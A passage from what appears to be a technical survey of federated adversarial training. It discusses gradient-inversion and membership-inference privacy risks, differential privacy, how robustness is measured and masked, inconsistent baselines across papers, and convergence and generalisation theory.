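They conclude that FedAvg itself resists this kind of attack. The first column supports this less well than the others, because an attacker who knew the settings did no worse after five epochs than after one. In most federations the server chooses these settings, so whoever controls it knows them. But a reconstruction with an SSIM of about 0.5 may not be much use to the attacker. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues found in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) that chest X-rays reconstructed at that level were still unrecognisable.

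Batch normalisation can help or hinder the attacker. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch, so the attacker has to know or guess both to reproduce the gradient. Huang and colleagues noticed that a leading attack assumed the attacker knew these statistics. Without them, the attack still recovered rough versions of 16 CIFAR-10 images but failed even on a single ImageNet photograph.

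The server can guess more easily when clients send their normalisation statistics. In the system that Hatamizadeh and colleagues studied, the running mean after each batch is 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the batch's mean. If the running mean goes from 2.0 to 2.1 after one batch, that batch's mean must have been 3.0. After 50 batches, the server can no longer separate the batches' individual contributions.

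Hatamizadeh and colleagues attacked nine clients that each made one pass over their X-rays between rounds of averaging. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 images, and the ninth had one. Only the client with one image leaked its data, although one of the others also took a single training step, on a batch of eight images.

Researchers disagree about how serious the threat is. According to Guo and colleagues, attacks by a server that follows the protocol are the most practical kind but not very effective. Attacks that tamper with the model work much better. Guo and colleagues recovered at least 60 of 64 images at every batch size up to 64 by inserting a specially designed layer. They discount such attacks because a client can detect the change, though this assumes that the client checks for it. Eltaras and colleagues take the threat more seriously and present a method that calculates the images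 in a small batch directly from the gradients, without tampering with the model. However, a server running FedAvg with several local steps doesn't receive the gradients themselves.

### The attack on adversarially trained models

Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, reconstructed images from batches of 256, far larger than earlier attacks could handle. The attacker controls the server, or has broken into it, and sees the shared model and each client's gradient. The attacker does not alter the model or send false parameters, so clients have nothing to detect.

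The attack first recovers each image's features, which enter the network's final layer. This layer has one set of weights per class. For the class $y_i$ of image $i$, the gradient of those weights is proportional to

$$-(1 - p_{i,y_i})\, r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} p_{j,y_i}\, r_j$$

where $r_i$ is the feature vector of image $i$ and $p_{j,c}$ is the probability that the model gives image $j$ of being in class $c$. The attacker wants $r_i$, and the sum is interference from the rest of the batch. The signs of the gradient also show which classes are present, because in common networks the features are never negative and only the first term has a minus sign. A client that keeps its class counts to itself, as in CalFAT, could still give away which classes a batch contains.

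Zhang, Chen and Li argue that adversarial training strengthens the first term. An adversarial example lowers the probability of the correct class, which makes $1 - p_{i,y_i}$ large. In their example with two images and five classes, the gradient under adversarial training is $-0.7\,r_1 + 0.2\,r_2$, which is mostly the first image. An ordinary model might be 99% sure of the first image's class and give the second image a 20% chance of belonging to the same class. The gradient would then be $-0.01\,r_1 + 0.2\,r_2$, which is almost entirely the second image.

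The explanation is incomplete, because high confidence also reduces the interference. If the ordinary model assigns 99% probability to the correct class for both images and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other four classes, the gradient is $-0.01\,r_1 + 0.0025\,r_2$, a slightly cleaner signal than the robust model's. The ordinary model does worse only when its confidence varies within the batch. This is probably common, since such models tend to make nearly certain predictions for most images and badly wrong ones for a few.

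In the second step, the attacker searches for an image whose features match the recovered ones. Earlier work had shown that this search produces meaningful pictures with adversarially trained models but noise with ordinary ones. The result is a copy of the altered image rather than the original, but the two look the same.

The experiments used 5,000 ImageNet photographs, each placed in five random batches. At a batch size of 256, the attack recovered the features of about 3,500 photographs almost perfectly from a robust ResNet-18, but fewer than 1,000 from an ordinary one. Among the robust networks, the number ranged from about 1,000 to 4,000. Feature recovery also improved with larger perturbation limits in training. Many of the reconstructed images clearly showed the object, sometimes down to the branches behind a bird, while those from ordinary models were unintelligible. These results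 count the best of the five attempts on each photograph, so an attacker with one update would do worse.

In the study, each client computes one gradient on one batch and sends it. In plain FAT, a client usually trains on many batches and often passes over its data several times, so the change in the final layer blends the features of many images. The experiments don't show how well the attack would work against FedAvg with several local steps.

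The attack also assumes that no two images in a batch share a class. Zhang, Chen and Li consider this realistic for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but in a random batch of 256 images, about 22% would share a class with at least one other. With CIFAR-10, any batch of more than ten images breaks the assumption. When images share a class, the attacker would recover a mixture of their features.

Some defences send such mixtures openly. In FedBAT and FatCC, every client sends the server its average features for each class. If a client has only one ship image, its average for ships is that image's features, and the attacker could go straight to the second step, however many local epochs the client had run. Label skew makes such cases more likely. FedBAT randomly crops, flips or rotates its images first, which may offer a little protection.

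### Recognising training images

An attacker with only the finished model can try to guess whether a given image was in the training set, which is called membership inference. For a hospital's model, this could reveal that someone was a patient there. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), Song and colleagues tested six common defences against adversarial examples in 2019, and all six made membership inference more successful. The paper attributes this to adversarial training, which can increase the influence of individual examples on the model.

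The larger gap between training and test performance suggests how such an attack could work. Suppose a model withstands PGD on 70% of its training images but only 40% of new ones. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model withstands PGD would be right about 70% of members and 60% of non-members, or 65% overall, versus 50% for a coin toss. Zhu and colleagues found gaps of this size in their CIFAR-10 experiments with plain FAT, where robust accuracy was roughly 26 to 47 points higher on the clients' training images than on test images.

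Other work from 2019 found that it is also easier to generate pictures resembling the training images from a robust model alone. The 2019 studies tested attacks on centrally trained models, but their results should still matter for federated ones because every client receives the finished model. Neither secure aggregation nor many local epochs hides that model from clients.

### What each method sends

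Several methods in earlier sections send something besides the model's parameters. The table shows what else each method sends and whether it would work under secure aggregation.

| Method | Sent besides the parameters | With secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FAT, DBFAT, CalFAT | Nothing further | Works unchanged |
| SFAT | Each client's adversarial loss | Server must see each loss and choose each client's weight |
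| FedDynAT | Fisher values, one per parameter | Works if clients rearrange the penalty |
| FedRBN | Normalisation statistics | Works for the parameters, but the server compares statistics client by client |
| EFAT | Altered public images, sent to other clients | Works for the parameters, but does not hide the altered images |
| FedBAT, FatCC | Average features for each class | Works if clients send these as sums and counts |
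| SAFE | Nothing further; normalisation layers stay behind until training ends | Works unchanged |

To compute the weighted average in plain FAT, each client can multiply its parameters by its number of images before the protocol adds up the results. The server then divides the sum by the total number of images.

SFAT cannot run unchanged because the server increases the weights of low-loss clients after receiving their models. An extra exchange would fix this. Clients could send their losses first, learn their weights, and scale their own parameters before the protocol adds them. The server would still see each client's loss, but that is a single number.

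FedDynAT's penalty refers to every other client's model, which seems to rule out secure aggregation. But it needs only sums. If two other clients have values of 0.5 and 1 for a parameter $\theta$, with Fisher values of 4 and 1, the penalty is

$$4(\theta - 0.5)^2 + (\theta - 1)^2 = 5\theta^2 - 6\theta + 2$$

The 5 is the sum of the Fisher values, and the 6 is twice the sum of each Fisher value times its parameter. The last term does not affect training. Clients could therefore submit the products of Fisher values and parameters as a third set of numbers, which would make the upload three times as large as in plain FAT instead of twice as large.

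Without this protection, the Fisher values may reveal a lot, because they are essentially averages of squared gradients at the client's final parameters. If a client has only one image, they could reveal the magnitude of every gradient entry, no matter how many local steps the client took.

FedRBN uses similarity between clients' statistics to decide whose statistics a client should borrow. Giving equal weight to all clients that train adversarially would require only the sum of their statistics, with little loss of robustness in the main test on digits. Krum, Bulyan and trimmed mean can't work from a sum alone, because they need the individual updates to find the false ones.

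### Adding differential privacy

The usual way to train with differential privacy is DP-SGD. For each image in a batch, the client computes a separate gradient and shortens it if its length exceeds a limit $C$. With $C = 1$, a gradient of $(3, 4)$, whose length is 5, becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. The client then sums the resulting gradients and adds random noise in proportion to $C$, so that no single image can influence the result much.

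Adversarial training fits this scheme if the client replaces each image with one altered version. PGD computes the change from only that image and the current model, so each image still contributes one clipped gradient. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* warns that training on several versions of an image takes much more time and memory, and that the client must track how much of the privacy budget those versions use.

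Batch normalisation is a bigger problem for DP-SGD because it makes each image's gradient depend on the rest of the batch. *Can collaborative learning be private, robust and scalable?* (Usynin, Klause and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with group normalisation, which normalises each image separately. FedRBN relies on batch normalisation, so it could not use DP-SGD without a redesign.

Usynin and colleagues combined DP-SGD, adversarial training and FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays of children, some with pneumonia. They used only two clients, one of them malicious. The privacy budgets were 1.7, 3.4 and 7.0, and adversarial examples made up 10% to 40% of the training data. Without differential privacy, adversarial training reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 by up to 13%. With differential privacy, accuracy fell much less, and robustness still improved significantly.

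The private models were already much less accurate and so had less accuracy to lose, which means this result does not show that privacy lets a model become robust with little loss of accuracy. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, a 2022 paper on poisoning, shows how quickly accuracy can fall as the privacy budget shrinks. Its models were trained on MNIST for five rounds, with a privacy guarantee that covered all of a client's data. Clean accuracy was 99.5% with a budget of 1.27, 96.5% with 0.66 and 89.0% with 0.43, all without adversarial training.

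DP-SGD also had mixed effects on attacks in Usynin and colleagues' experiments. It greatly reduced the damage from a client that submitted adversarial examples during training, even when these made up 40% of the data. When an attacker used an ordinary model to prepare adversarial examples, the private model kept 30% accuracy and the ordinary one 5%. But in some tests, adversarial examples prepared on one private model fooled another of the same design almost every time. A hospital that publishes a private model could therefore help people attack similar ones.

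Other researchers disagree about whether differential privacy weakens robustness, though most of their evidence comes from central training. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) found signs that private models are easier to fool. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) offers theoretical support. Its upper bound on the loss under attack grows with the amount of noise, though the actual loss might be much lower.

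*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) instead attributes poor robustness to the choice of training settings. Changing the learning rate of a private CIFAR-10 model raised robust accuracy from 27.0% to 81.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 89.5%. Someone who tuned only for clean accuracy would have picked the first learning rate and concluded that privacy destroys robustness. The attack must have been fairly weak, though, because 81% is higher than the best AutoAttack result for CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison.

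*Understanding the Interplay between Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* (2021) considers federated learning in which clients add noise, and derives a theoretical link between privacy and a new definition of robustness. Any such link should be interpreted carefully because differential privacy limits the effect of changing a training record, while an adversarial example changes an input to the trained model.

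In *Fed-Safe*, Darzi, Sijtsema and van Ooijen (2023) cite Zhang, Chen and Li's attack and propose a defence for hospitals. Clients train with differential privacy on unaltered images. The server combines their models, trains the result on adversarial examples from its own dataset, and adds noise before sending it back. The tests used three clients with brain scans or tissue images.

Differential privacy reduced the average attack success rate from 12.2% to 9.6% on tissue images and from 6.4% to 0.3% on brain scans. These figures are hard to interpret because they count how often an attack changes the model's answer, so a model that always gives the same answer would score zero. On the brain scans, the rate stayed at about 0.3% whether the perturbation limit was 0.01 or 0.07, as one would expect if the model had nearly stopped responding to its input. Darzi and colleagues do not report accuracy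 on clean images, which would settle whether this happened. They also did not try to reconstruct any images, so the experiments do not show whether differential privacy stops reconstruction, the attack that prompted its use.

### SAFE and brain signals

*SAFE* aims for accuracy, robustness and privacy together in brain–computer interfaces, which translate electrical signals from the scalp into commands. Each client holds one person's recordings. The signals can reveal illnesses and mental states, and they vary so much between people that a model often works badly for a new user.

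SAFE keeps the batch-normalisation layers on the clients during training and normalises every batch by its own mean and variance, including at test time. Clients train on FGSM examples. Before computing each update, they also shift the model's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the loss, which favours models less sensitive to small parameter changes.

The experiments covered five datasets and always tested on a person whose data was not used in training. The table shows how much each component contributed on two of them. In MI1, people imagined one of six movements, so chance accuracy is 16.7%. In ERP1, the model had to detect the brain's response to a target, and chance accuracy is 50%. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then average accuracy under attacks with full access to the model.

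| Training | MI1 | ERP1 |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.5 / 10.3 | 77.2 / 67.0 |
| With FGSM training only | 26.1 / 20.3 | 79.2 / 72.6 |
| With local normalisation only | 42.3 / 12.9 | 81.2 / 71.0 |
| With local normalisation and FGSM training | 40.7 / 25.0 | 80.4 / 73.8 |
| Full SAFE | 41.9 / 27.8 | 81.6 / 75.1 |

On MI1, adversarial training alone lowered clean accuracy by 9.4 points, but by only 1.6 points with local normalisation. Full SAFE was 0.4 points less accurate than local normalisation alone on MI1 and 0.4 points more accurate on ERP1. Across the five datasets, it was 0.6 to 3.0 points more accurate than ordinary training on everyone's pooled data. The pooled model did not use local normalisation, so this advantage probably comes from better handling of differences between people, and it does not show that federated training is itself more accurate.

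For privacy, SAFE keeps the recordings and, during training, the normalisation layers on the client. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that withholding the normalisation statistics makes inversion harder. But SAFE adds no noise and does not hide individual updates from the server, so it relies on a trusted institution, such as a hospital, to run the server. In the smallest dataset, each person had 160 recordings, enough for only ten training steps between averages. The experiments measured accuracy and robustness but did not test whether recordings could be reconstructed or participants identified.

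## How robustness is measured and what has been proved

Nearly every robust accuracy reported in this field is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under one particular attack. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is robust there, because a better attack might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change.

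AutoAttack tightens this limit, because an image has to survive all four of its attacks. A certificate works from the other side. It proves that no change within some radius alters the model's answer, so the share of inputs with a correct and certified answer is a lower limit. For the same model and the same permitted changes,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{AutoAttack accuracy}$$

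The upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks can be far from the lower bound from certification. In Zizzo and colleagues' work on certification, an honestly trained MNIST model scored 92.0% under PGD, but their method could not certify any images at the perturbation limit used in training. If PGD used the same perturbation limit, the model's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 92%.

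### Gradient masking

PGD depends entirely on the gradient of the loss. For cross-entropy, this is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_j \big(p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = y]\big)\, \nabla_x z_j$$

where $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$, $p_j$ is its probability, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the correct class $y$ and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 1, every coefficient in the sum is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

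Suppose a model gives a photograph logits of 2 for cat and 0 for dog, and a permitted change could reduce the gap by 3. The model is vulnerable, and PGD can find the change because the probability of cat is only 88%. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, the model still gives the same answer to every image, so it is just as vulnerable. But the gap is now 200, and the probability of dog is about $10^{-87}$, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient then vanishes, PGD stays where it started, and the photograph is wrongly counted as robust.

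This is an extreme case of gradient masking, which also occurs when a model adds random noise or has a very uneven loss. Masking can be deliberate, as in the attack on Krum that made a model with 0.3% robust accuracy appear to have 82%.

AutoAttack has several ways around the problem. One of its two versions of PGD replaces cross-entropy with the ratio

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

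where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged. Both versions choose their own step sizes, so a researcher can't weaken them by accident with a poor setting. Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake.

### Why a gain under PGD can vanish

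Masking is only one reason why an improvement under PGD may not hold under AutoAttack. A model can also adapt to the particular attack used in training. In *CalFAT*, clients train against ten steps of PGD with a step size of 2/255, and the PGD-20 test uses the same step size and $\varepsilon$, so it closely resembles the training attack. AutoAttack also targets particular wrong classes in turn, whereas ordinary PGD only searches for inputs that make the correct class less likely and may miss the wrong class that is easiest to reach.

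CalFAT's lead over plain FAT shrank from 4.4 points under PGD-20 to 0.4 under AutoAttack. In the same experiments, the best algorithm for the server also depended on which of the two attacks was used to measure robustness.

| Server's algorithm | Plain FAT, PGD-20 | Plain FAT, AutoAttack | CalFAT, PGD-20 | CalFAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 26.74% | 22.47% | 31.12% | 22.91% |
| FedProx | 28.48% | 21.31% | 32.79% | 22.83% |
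| Scaffold | 27.46% | 20.27% | 32.94% | 21.94% |

Of FedAvg, FedProx and Scaffold, Scaffold makes CalFAT the most robust under PGD-20 but the least robust under AutoAttack. With plain FAT, FedProx and Scaffold both do better than FedAvg under PGD-20 but worse under AutoAttack. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhu and colleagues, however, FedProx and Scaffold improved plain FAT under both tests, so this reversal is not a general property of the algorithms.

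A few simple checks can reveal masking without a full investigation. Multi-step attacks should do more damage than single-step ones, and attacks that use gradients should normally do more damage than those that don't. The CIFAR-100 results of Zhang, Li and colleagues pass the second check. DBFAT's accuracy was 31.6% under Square Attack alone, 24.5% under PGD-20 and 22.5% under AutoAttack. If Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, had done more damage than PGD, masking would have been the likely explanation. Some results described earlier fail such checks. For example, FAML was more accurate under BIM, a multi-step attack, than under the single-step FGSM.

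AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so someone who knows how a defence works may design a stronger attack against it. It also tests only the kind of change the tester chooses. Zhu and colleagues and *CalFAT* both use the same $\varepsilon$ in testing as in training, so their results do not show what happens when the attacker uses a larger one. Zhu and colleagues also raise the case where different clients face different kinds of attack, which nobody has examined much.

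### One baseline, three results

Three of the main papers report very different results for plain FAT on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, even though it should be a fixed baseline for measuring new methods.

| | Zhu and colleagues (SFAT) | *CalFAT* | Zhang, Li and colleagues (DBFAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 58.13% | 46.96% | 15.27% |
| PGD-20 accuracy | 32.56% | 26.74% | 13.00% |
| AutoAttack accuracy | 29.17% | 22.47% | 8.63% |
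| Clients | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Clients per round | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Data split | Skew parameter $s = 2$ | Dirichlet, 0.1 | Dirichlet 0.5 or sharding |
| Network | Network-in-Network | Small convolutional network | Larger convolutional network |
| Local epochs | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Images processed per round | 500,000 | 50,000 | About 25,000 |

The last row can be calculated from the others and the size of CIFAR-10's training set, which is 50,000 images. Zhu and colleagues' clients passed over the whole dataset 1,000 times in 100 rounds, while *CalFAT*'s clients did so 150 times in 150 rounds. Most of the difference between the first two columns must come from the network, the data split and the training settings rather than the number of passes. When Zhu and colleagues reduced local training to one epoch, which gives 100 passes in total, plain FAT still reached 57.6% clean accuracy and 33.2% under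 PGD-20.

Changing only the network can have an effect this large. The next table shows clean accuracy followed by PGD-20 accuracy from *CalFAT*, and its rows differ only in the network.

| Network | Plain FAT | TRADES | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 47.2 / 26.5 | 46.1 / 26.3 | 53.2 / 26.2 |
| VGG-8 | 62.2 / 34.9 | 47.2 / 30.4 | 59.6 / 35.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 65.5 / 30.0 | 54.6 / 35.0 | 67.5 / 38.3 |

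Plain FAT's clean accuracy differs by 18 points between the first and last rows. Under PGD-20, plain FAT is 4.5 points ahead of TRADES with VGG-8 but five points behind it with ResNet-18, so testing only one of these networks would lead to a conclusion that the other contradicts.

Ranking methods by their published figures gives misleading results. Under AutoAttack, CalFAT scored 22.9% and DBFAT 21.2% in their own papers, while plain FAT scored 29.2% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. These figures would rank FAT above both methods, even though each outperforms it when compared with it directly. In their test of FedProphet, Tang and colleagues measured an even higher 55.0% under AutoAttack for plain FAT with VGG16, also with label skew. That is slightly above the average for centrally trained models in Bunzel's comparison.

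Even the reported effect of adding clients differs between papers. In *CalFAT*, plain FAT's clean accuracy fell from 47.0% to 23.9% when the number of clients rose from five to 100. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, it stayed between 56% and 61% as the number rose from ten to 50. The skew parameter may explain part of the difference. With $s = 2$, the formula gives a client 82% of the images in its majority classes when there are ten clients, 52% when there are 25, and 2% when there are 50. At 50 clients, the images are split evenly, so if Zhu and colleagues kept $s$ at 2, adding clients also removed the skew.

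Chance is a smaller problem, though perhaps a larger one than the papers suggest. *CalFAT* reports averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.1 points. Yet CalFAT's clean accuracy was 71.5% at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2 and only 70.0% at 0.3, where the skew is milder and the task should be easier. A likely reason is that a random split of the data among five clients can make the task easier or harder, and repeated runs on the same split do not capture this. CalFAT's lead of 0.4 points under AutoAttack is several times the reported standard deviation, but a different split could easily erase it.

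Comparisons within one paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers, since at least the network and the split are the same, but they still favour the method the researchers tuned most carefully. DBFAT's large lead over plain FAT in its own paper disappeared when Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues tested the method. The field would benefit from an agreed benchmark with fixed splits, networks and numbers of rounds, which would take little effort to set up.

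### The distance from centralised training

Centralised training has a public benchmark, RobustBench, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with $\varepsilon$ = 8/255 for its main CIFAR-10 list. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 comparison was 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.3% under AutoAttack. Plain FAT reached 29.2% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, 46 points below that model's accuracy under AutoAttack.

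Federated learning accounts for only a small part of this gap. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same small network centrally on all the data, it reached 38.2% under PGD-20, only 5.6 points more than plain FAT. The remaining gap of about 40 points comes mainly from the much larger networks and additional training images used for the best centralised results. A federation with powerful computers could use a larger network, but additional images are harder to get unless the clients can use public or synthetic ones.

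SFAT raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.5 points and CalFAT by 0.4, while a better network and more data raise it by tens of points. Improvements found with weak models may disappear with strong ones, or they may grow, as CalFAT's lead under PGD-20 did with ResNet-18. Nobody has yet run these methods at the scale of the best centralised models.

### Small images, tuning and real use

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. *CalFAT* and Zhang, Li and colleagues also used 12 classes of ImageNet photographs, but both shrank them from 224 × 224 pixels to 64 × 64 to speed up training, which removes more than nine-tenths of the pixels. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 images, plain FAT reached 26.3% clean accuracy and 10.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. DBFAT raised these to 38.2% and 14.0%. DBFAT was the best method tested, but it is still a weak defence because it misclassified about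 six in seven images under attack.

A few evaluations use larger images, such as FedProphet's on Caltech-256 and FedAPT's on ImageNet, though FedAPT used an $\varepsilon$ of only 1/255 and relied on a pretrained model.

Tuning is a less visible problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues chose DBFAT's $\beta$ separately for each dataset by comparing measured accuracies. Zhu and colleagues recommend increasing SFAT's $\alpha$ gradually until performance drops, and the value they chose varies with the dataset and the server's algorithm. Researchers can measure performance on a common test set in an experiment, but a real federation has no such set because nobody holds everyone's data.

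Clients could partly solve this difficulty by each attacking the model on their own held-out images and reporting how many it still classified correctly. Robust accuracy is an average over images, so adding up these counts gives exactly the accuracy on the combined held-out data. The greater obstacle is the amount of computation. Trying six values of $\alpha$ for 100 rounds each takes 600 rounds, and the clients must run strong attacks at the end of each trial. A method that works without tuning would therefore be more useful to a federation than its published accuracy suggests.

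Measured robustness also depends on which round is evaluated. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, plain FAT lost up to 13 points of robust accuracy between its best round and its last. If a researcher uses the test images to pick the best round, the reported accuracy is somewhat too high, and a federation without held-out data could not reproduce it.

No one seems to have published an account of federated adversarial training in real use. *CalFAT* gives misdiagnosis and financial loss as reasons for wanting robust federated models, and argues that the technique suits small groups of organisations with powerful computers better than large groups of phones. But its experiments simulated all the clients on one server with eight graphics cards. Zhang, Li and colleagues also used eight graphics cards. Simulation is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but it omits clients that drop out, slow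 connections, data whose distribution changes over time, and real attackers, who might not keep to an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255.

### Does training converge?

Theory can establish some things that experiments cannot, provided that its assumptions hold. The most basic question is whether federated adversarial training reaches a low loss at all. It might not, because the clients solve a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, take several local steps before the server averages their models, and hold different data.

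Li, Song and Yang (2022), in *Federated Adversarial Learning*, proved convergence despite all three difficulties for a two-layer network with an extremely large number of neurons. In such a network, the parameters need to move only slightly from their random starting values to fit the training data, which makes each step's effect much easier to predict. With suitable learning rates and enough rounds, the lowest adversarial training loss reached in any round can be made arbitrarily small, even with non-IID data.

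The result builds on work on centralised training. An earlier proof required a network width of $(1/\tau)^{\Omega(d)}$ to reach a robust loss of $\tau$ with $d$ input values. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072, so the required width would have thousands of digits. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) reduced the required width to a polynomial in $d$ and $n/\tau$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and used the common ReLU activation.

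Proofs of this kind need the training examples to be far enough apart. If a cat and a dog in the training set differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ in every pixel value, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and no model can classify that image correctly in both cases. A very low adversarial loss is then impossible, however wide the network.

Li, Song and Yang's theorem has limited relevance to practice. Real networks have many layers, are far too narrow for it to apply, and don't reach a very low loss. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FAT's robust accuracy on the clients' own training images was between 59% and 80%. The theorem also covers only training loss, so a network that memorised its training images and perturbed versions of them would satisfy it but could still fail on every new image under attack.

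Other work studies federated min-max problems in general. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Minimax Optimization in Federated Learning* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists adversarial training among the applications. The paper does not restrict the shape of the loss as a function of the model's parameters, but it does restrict the adversary's side of the problem. If the objective is merely concave for the adversary, its method needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\tau^6$ to reach a target accuracy $\tau$, down from $1/\tau^7$ in earlier work. Halving $\tau$ then takes 64 times as many rounds instead of 128. Under the stronger Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, in which a small gradient guarantees that the adversary is close to its best move, another of the paper's methods needs only four times as many rounds when $\tau$ is halved.

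These conditions may not hold when the adversary alters images. A concave objective has no separate local peaks, so PGD would always move toward the worst possible change. A neural network's loss can have many such peaks, which is why testers restart PGD from several random points. Zhu and colleagues' theorems for SFAT rest on even stronger assumptions of this kind.

### Will robustness carry over to new images?

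Ding and colleagues studied the gap between the adversarial loss on training data and on new data, which the convergence results don't cover. Their approach measures stability, meaning how much the model's loss on an image changes when that image is replaced on one client and the model is trained again. If the expected change never exceeds some amount, the expected gap doesn't exceed it either.

The usual stability proofs fail for adversarial training because its loss has kinks. If a model's score for the correct class is $wx$, the attacker lowers it to $wx - \varepsilon|w|$, and the slope of $|w|$ jumps from −1 to 1 as $w$ passes zero. Ding and colleagues compared three ways of dealing with this. Surrogate smoothing keeps the kinks and adds an error term to account for them. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the model's parameters and averages the loss over $Q$ draws, which smooths out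 the kinks. The third uses a very wide network, whose loss is smooth under certain assumptions.

For plain FAT with surrogate smoothing, the gap is at most of the order of

$$\rho T \log T + \frac{T\sqrt{\Delta \log T}}{m\, n_{\min}} + \frac{T \log T\,(\rho + 1)\, D_{\max}}{m\, n_{\min}}$$

and with randomised smoothing it is at most of the order of

$$\frac{T^{1/4}\log T}{\sqrt{Q}} + \frac{T^{3/4}\sqrt{\Delta}}{m\, n_{\min}} + \frac{T\,\big((\rho + 1)\, D_{\max}\big)^{1/3}}{m\, n_{\min}}$$

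Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $\rho$ the strength of the attack, $m$ the number of clients, $n_{\min}$ the size of the smallest client's dataset, $\Delta$ the gap between the initial loss and its minimum, and $D_{\max}$ the largest difference between the distributions.

More data reduces the last two terms of each bound but not the first. With $\rho$ = 8/255 and 1,000 rounds, the first term is about 217 for surrogate smoothing and $39/\sqrt{Q}$ for randomised smoothing, before multiplication by unknown constants. These values show how quickly the bounds grow and why Ding and colleagues recommend randomised smoothing, but they don't predict a real gap. Increasing $Q$ lowers the bound further, but each draw requires another gradient of the adversarial loss, so even $Q = 4$ roughly quadruples the client's computation.

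Because the bounds depend on $n_{\min}$, they are pessimistic when clients hold different amounts of data. If four clients hold 10,000 images each and a fifth holds 100, then $m\, n_{\min}$ is 500, although the federation has 40,100 images.

In the experiments on SVHN, randomised smoothing had the smallest gap between training and test accuracy, as the bounds suggest. The gap also shrank when Ding and colleagues added clients, and they infer that having more clients spreads out the effect of differences in their data. A simpler explanation is that adding clients made their data more alike. Ding and colleagues set the skew parameter to 1, which gives each client 91% of the images in its majority classes when there are ten clients but 61% when there are 40.

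The bounds cover new images from the clients that took part in training, but not images from a hospital that joins later with different patients. They also take $D_{\max}$ as given rather than deriving it from anything a federation could measure.

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a derivation could look like, though for Byzantine clients rather than altered inputs. Earlier theory assumed a bound, with a constant $B$, on how much honest clients' gradients differ, and concluded that no algorithm could tolerate more than a fraction $1/(2 + B^2)$ of dishonest clients, which is a quarter when $B^2 = 2$. Toso and colleagues calculated the differences for linear regression and found that the quantity corresponding to $B^2$ shrinks in proportion as each client uses more fresh examples per round.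 The condition on $B$ then becomes a requirement for enough data. The calculation depends on simple models and new data in every round, so it would be difficult to extend to neural networks that train on PGD images.

### Guarantees under affine shifts

FedRobust has the most complete theory of any method here because it assumes a simpler attacker, limited to a single distortion per client. Reisizadeh and colleagues proved that training converges, that performance carries over from training data to test data, and that the resulting classifier withstands certain shifts in the data distribution.

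The convergence proof for FedRobust covers two cases. When both the model's and the attacker's sides of the problem satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, FedRobust approaches a saddle point, where neither side can improve its position alone. The second case requires only the attacker's side to satisfy the condition, which is more realistic for neural networks.

The penalty $\lambda$ helps to meet the condition on the attacker's side. If the loss curves upwards by at most $L$ as the distortion changes, the penalised objective has a single peak whenever $2\lambda > L$. But the penalty also limits the attacker. If the loss has a gradient of length $g$ at the undistorted images, the worst distortion then has a size of at most

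$$\frac{g}{2\lambda - L}$$

With $g = 2$ and $L = 10$, the limit is 1 for $\lambda = 6$ and 0.05 for $\lambda = 25$. The proof is therefore easiest to apply when the distortions are small, and a federation that wants protection against large ones has to choose $\lambda$ near the edge of what the theory allows. (It would also have to know $L$, which is hard to calculate for a neural network.)

The robustness guarantee is stated in terms of Wasserstein distance, the average distance that data points have to move to turn one distribution into another. It covers shifts with the affine structure that FedRobust trains against, such as when a new camera makes every image darker. The guarantee does not cover PGD's separate changes to each image, so only experiments support FedRobust's resistance to PGD.

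### Certificates from randomised smoothing

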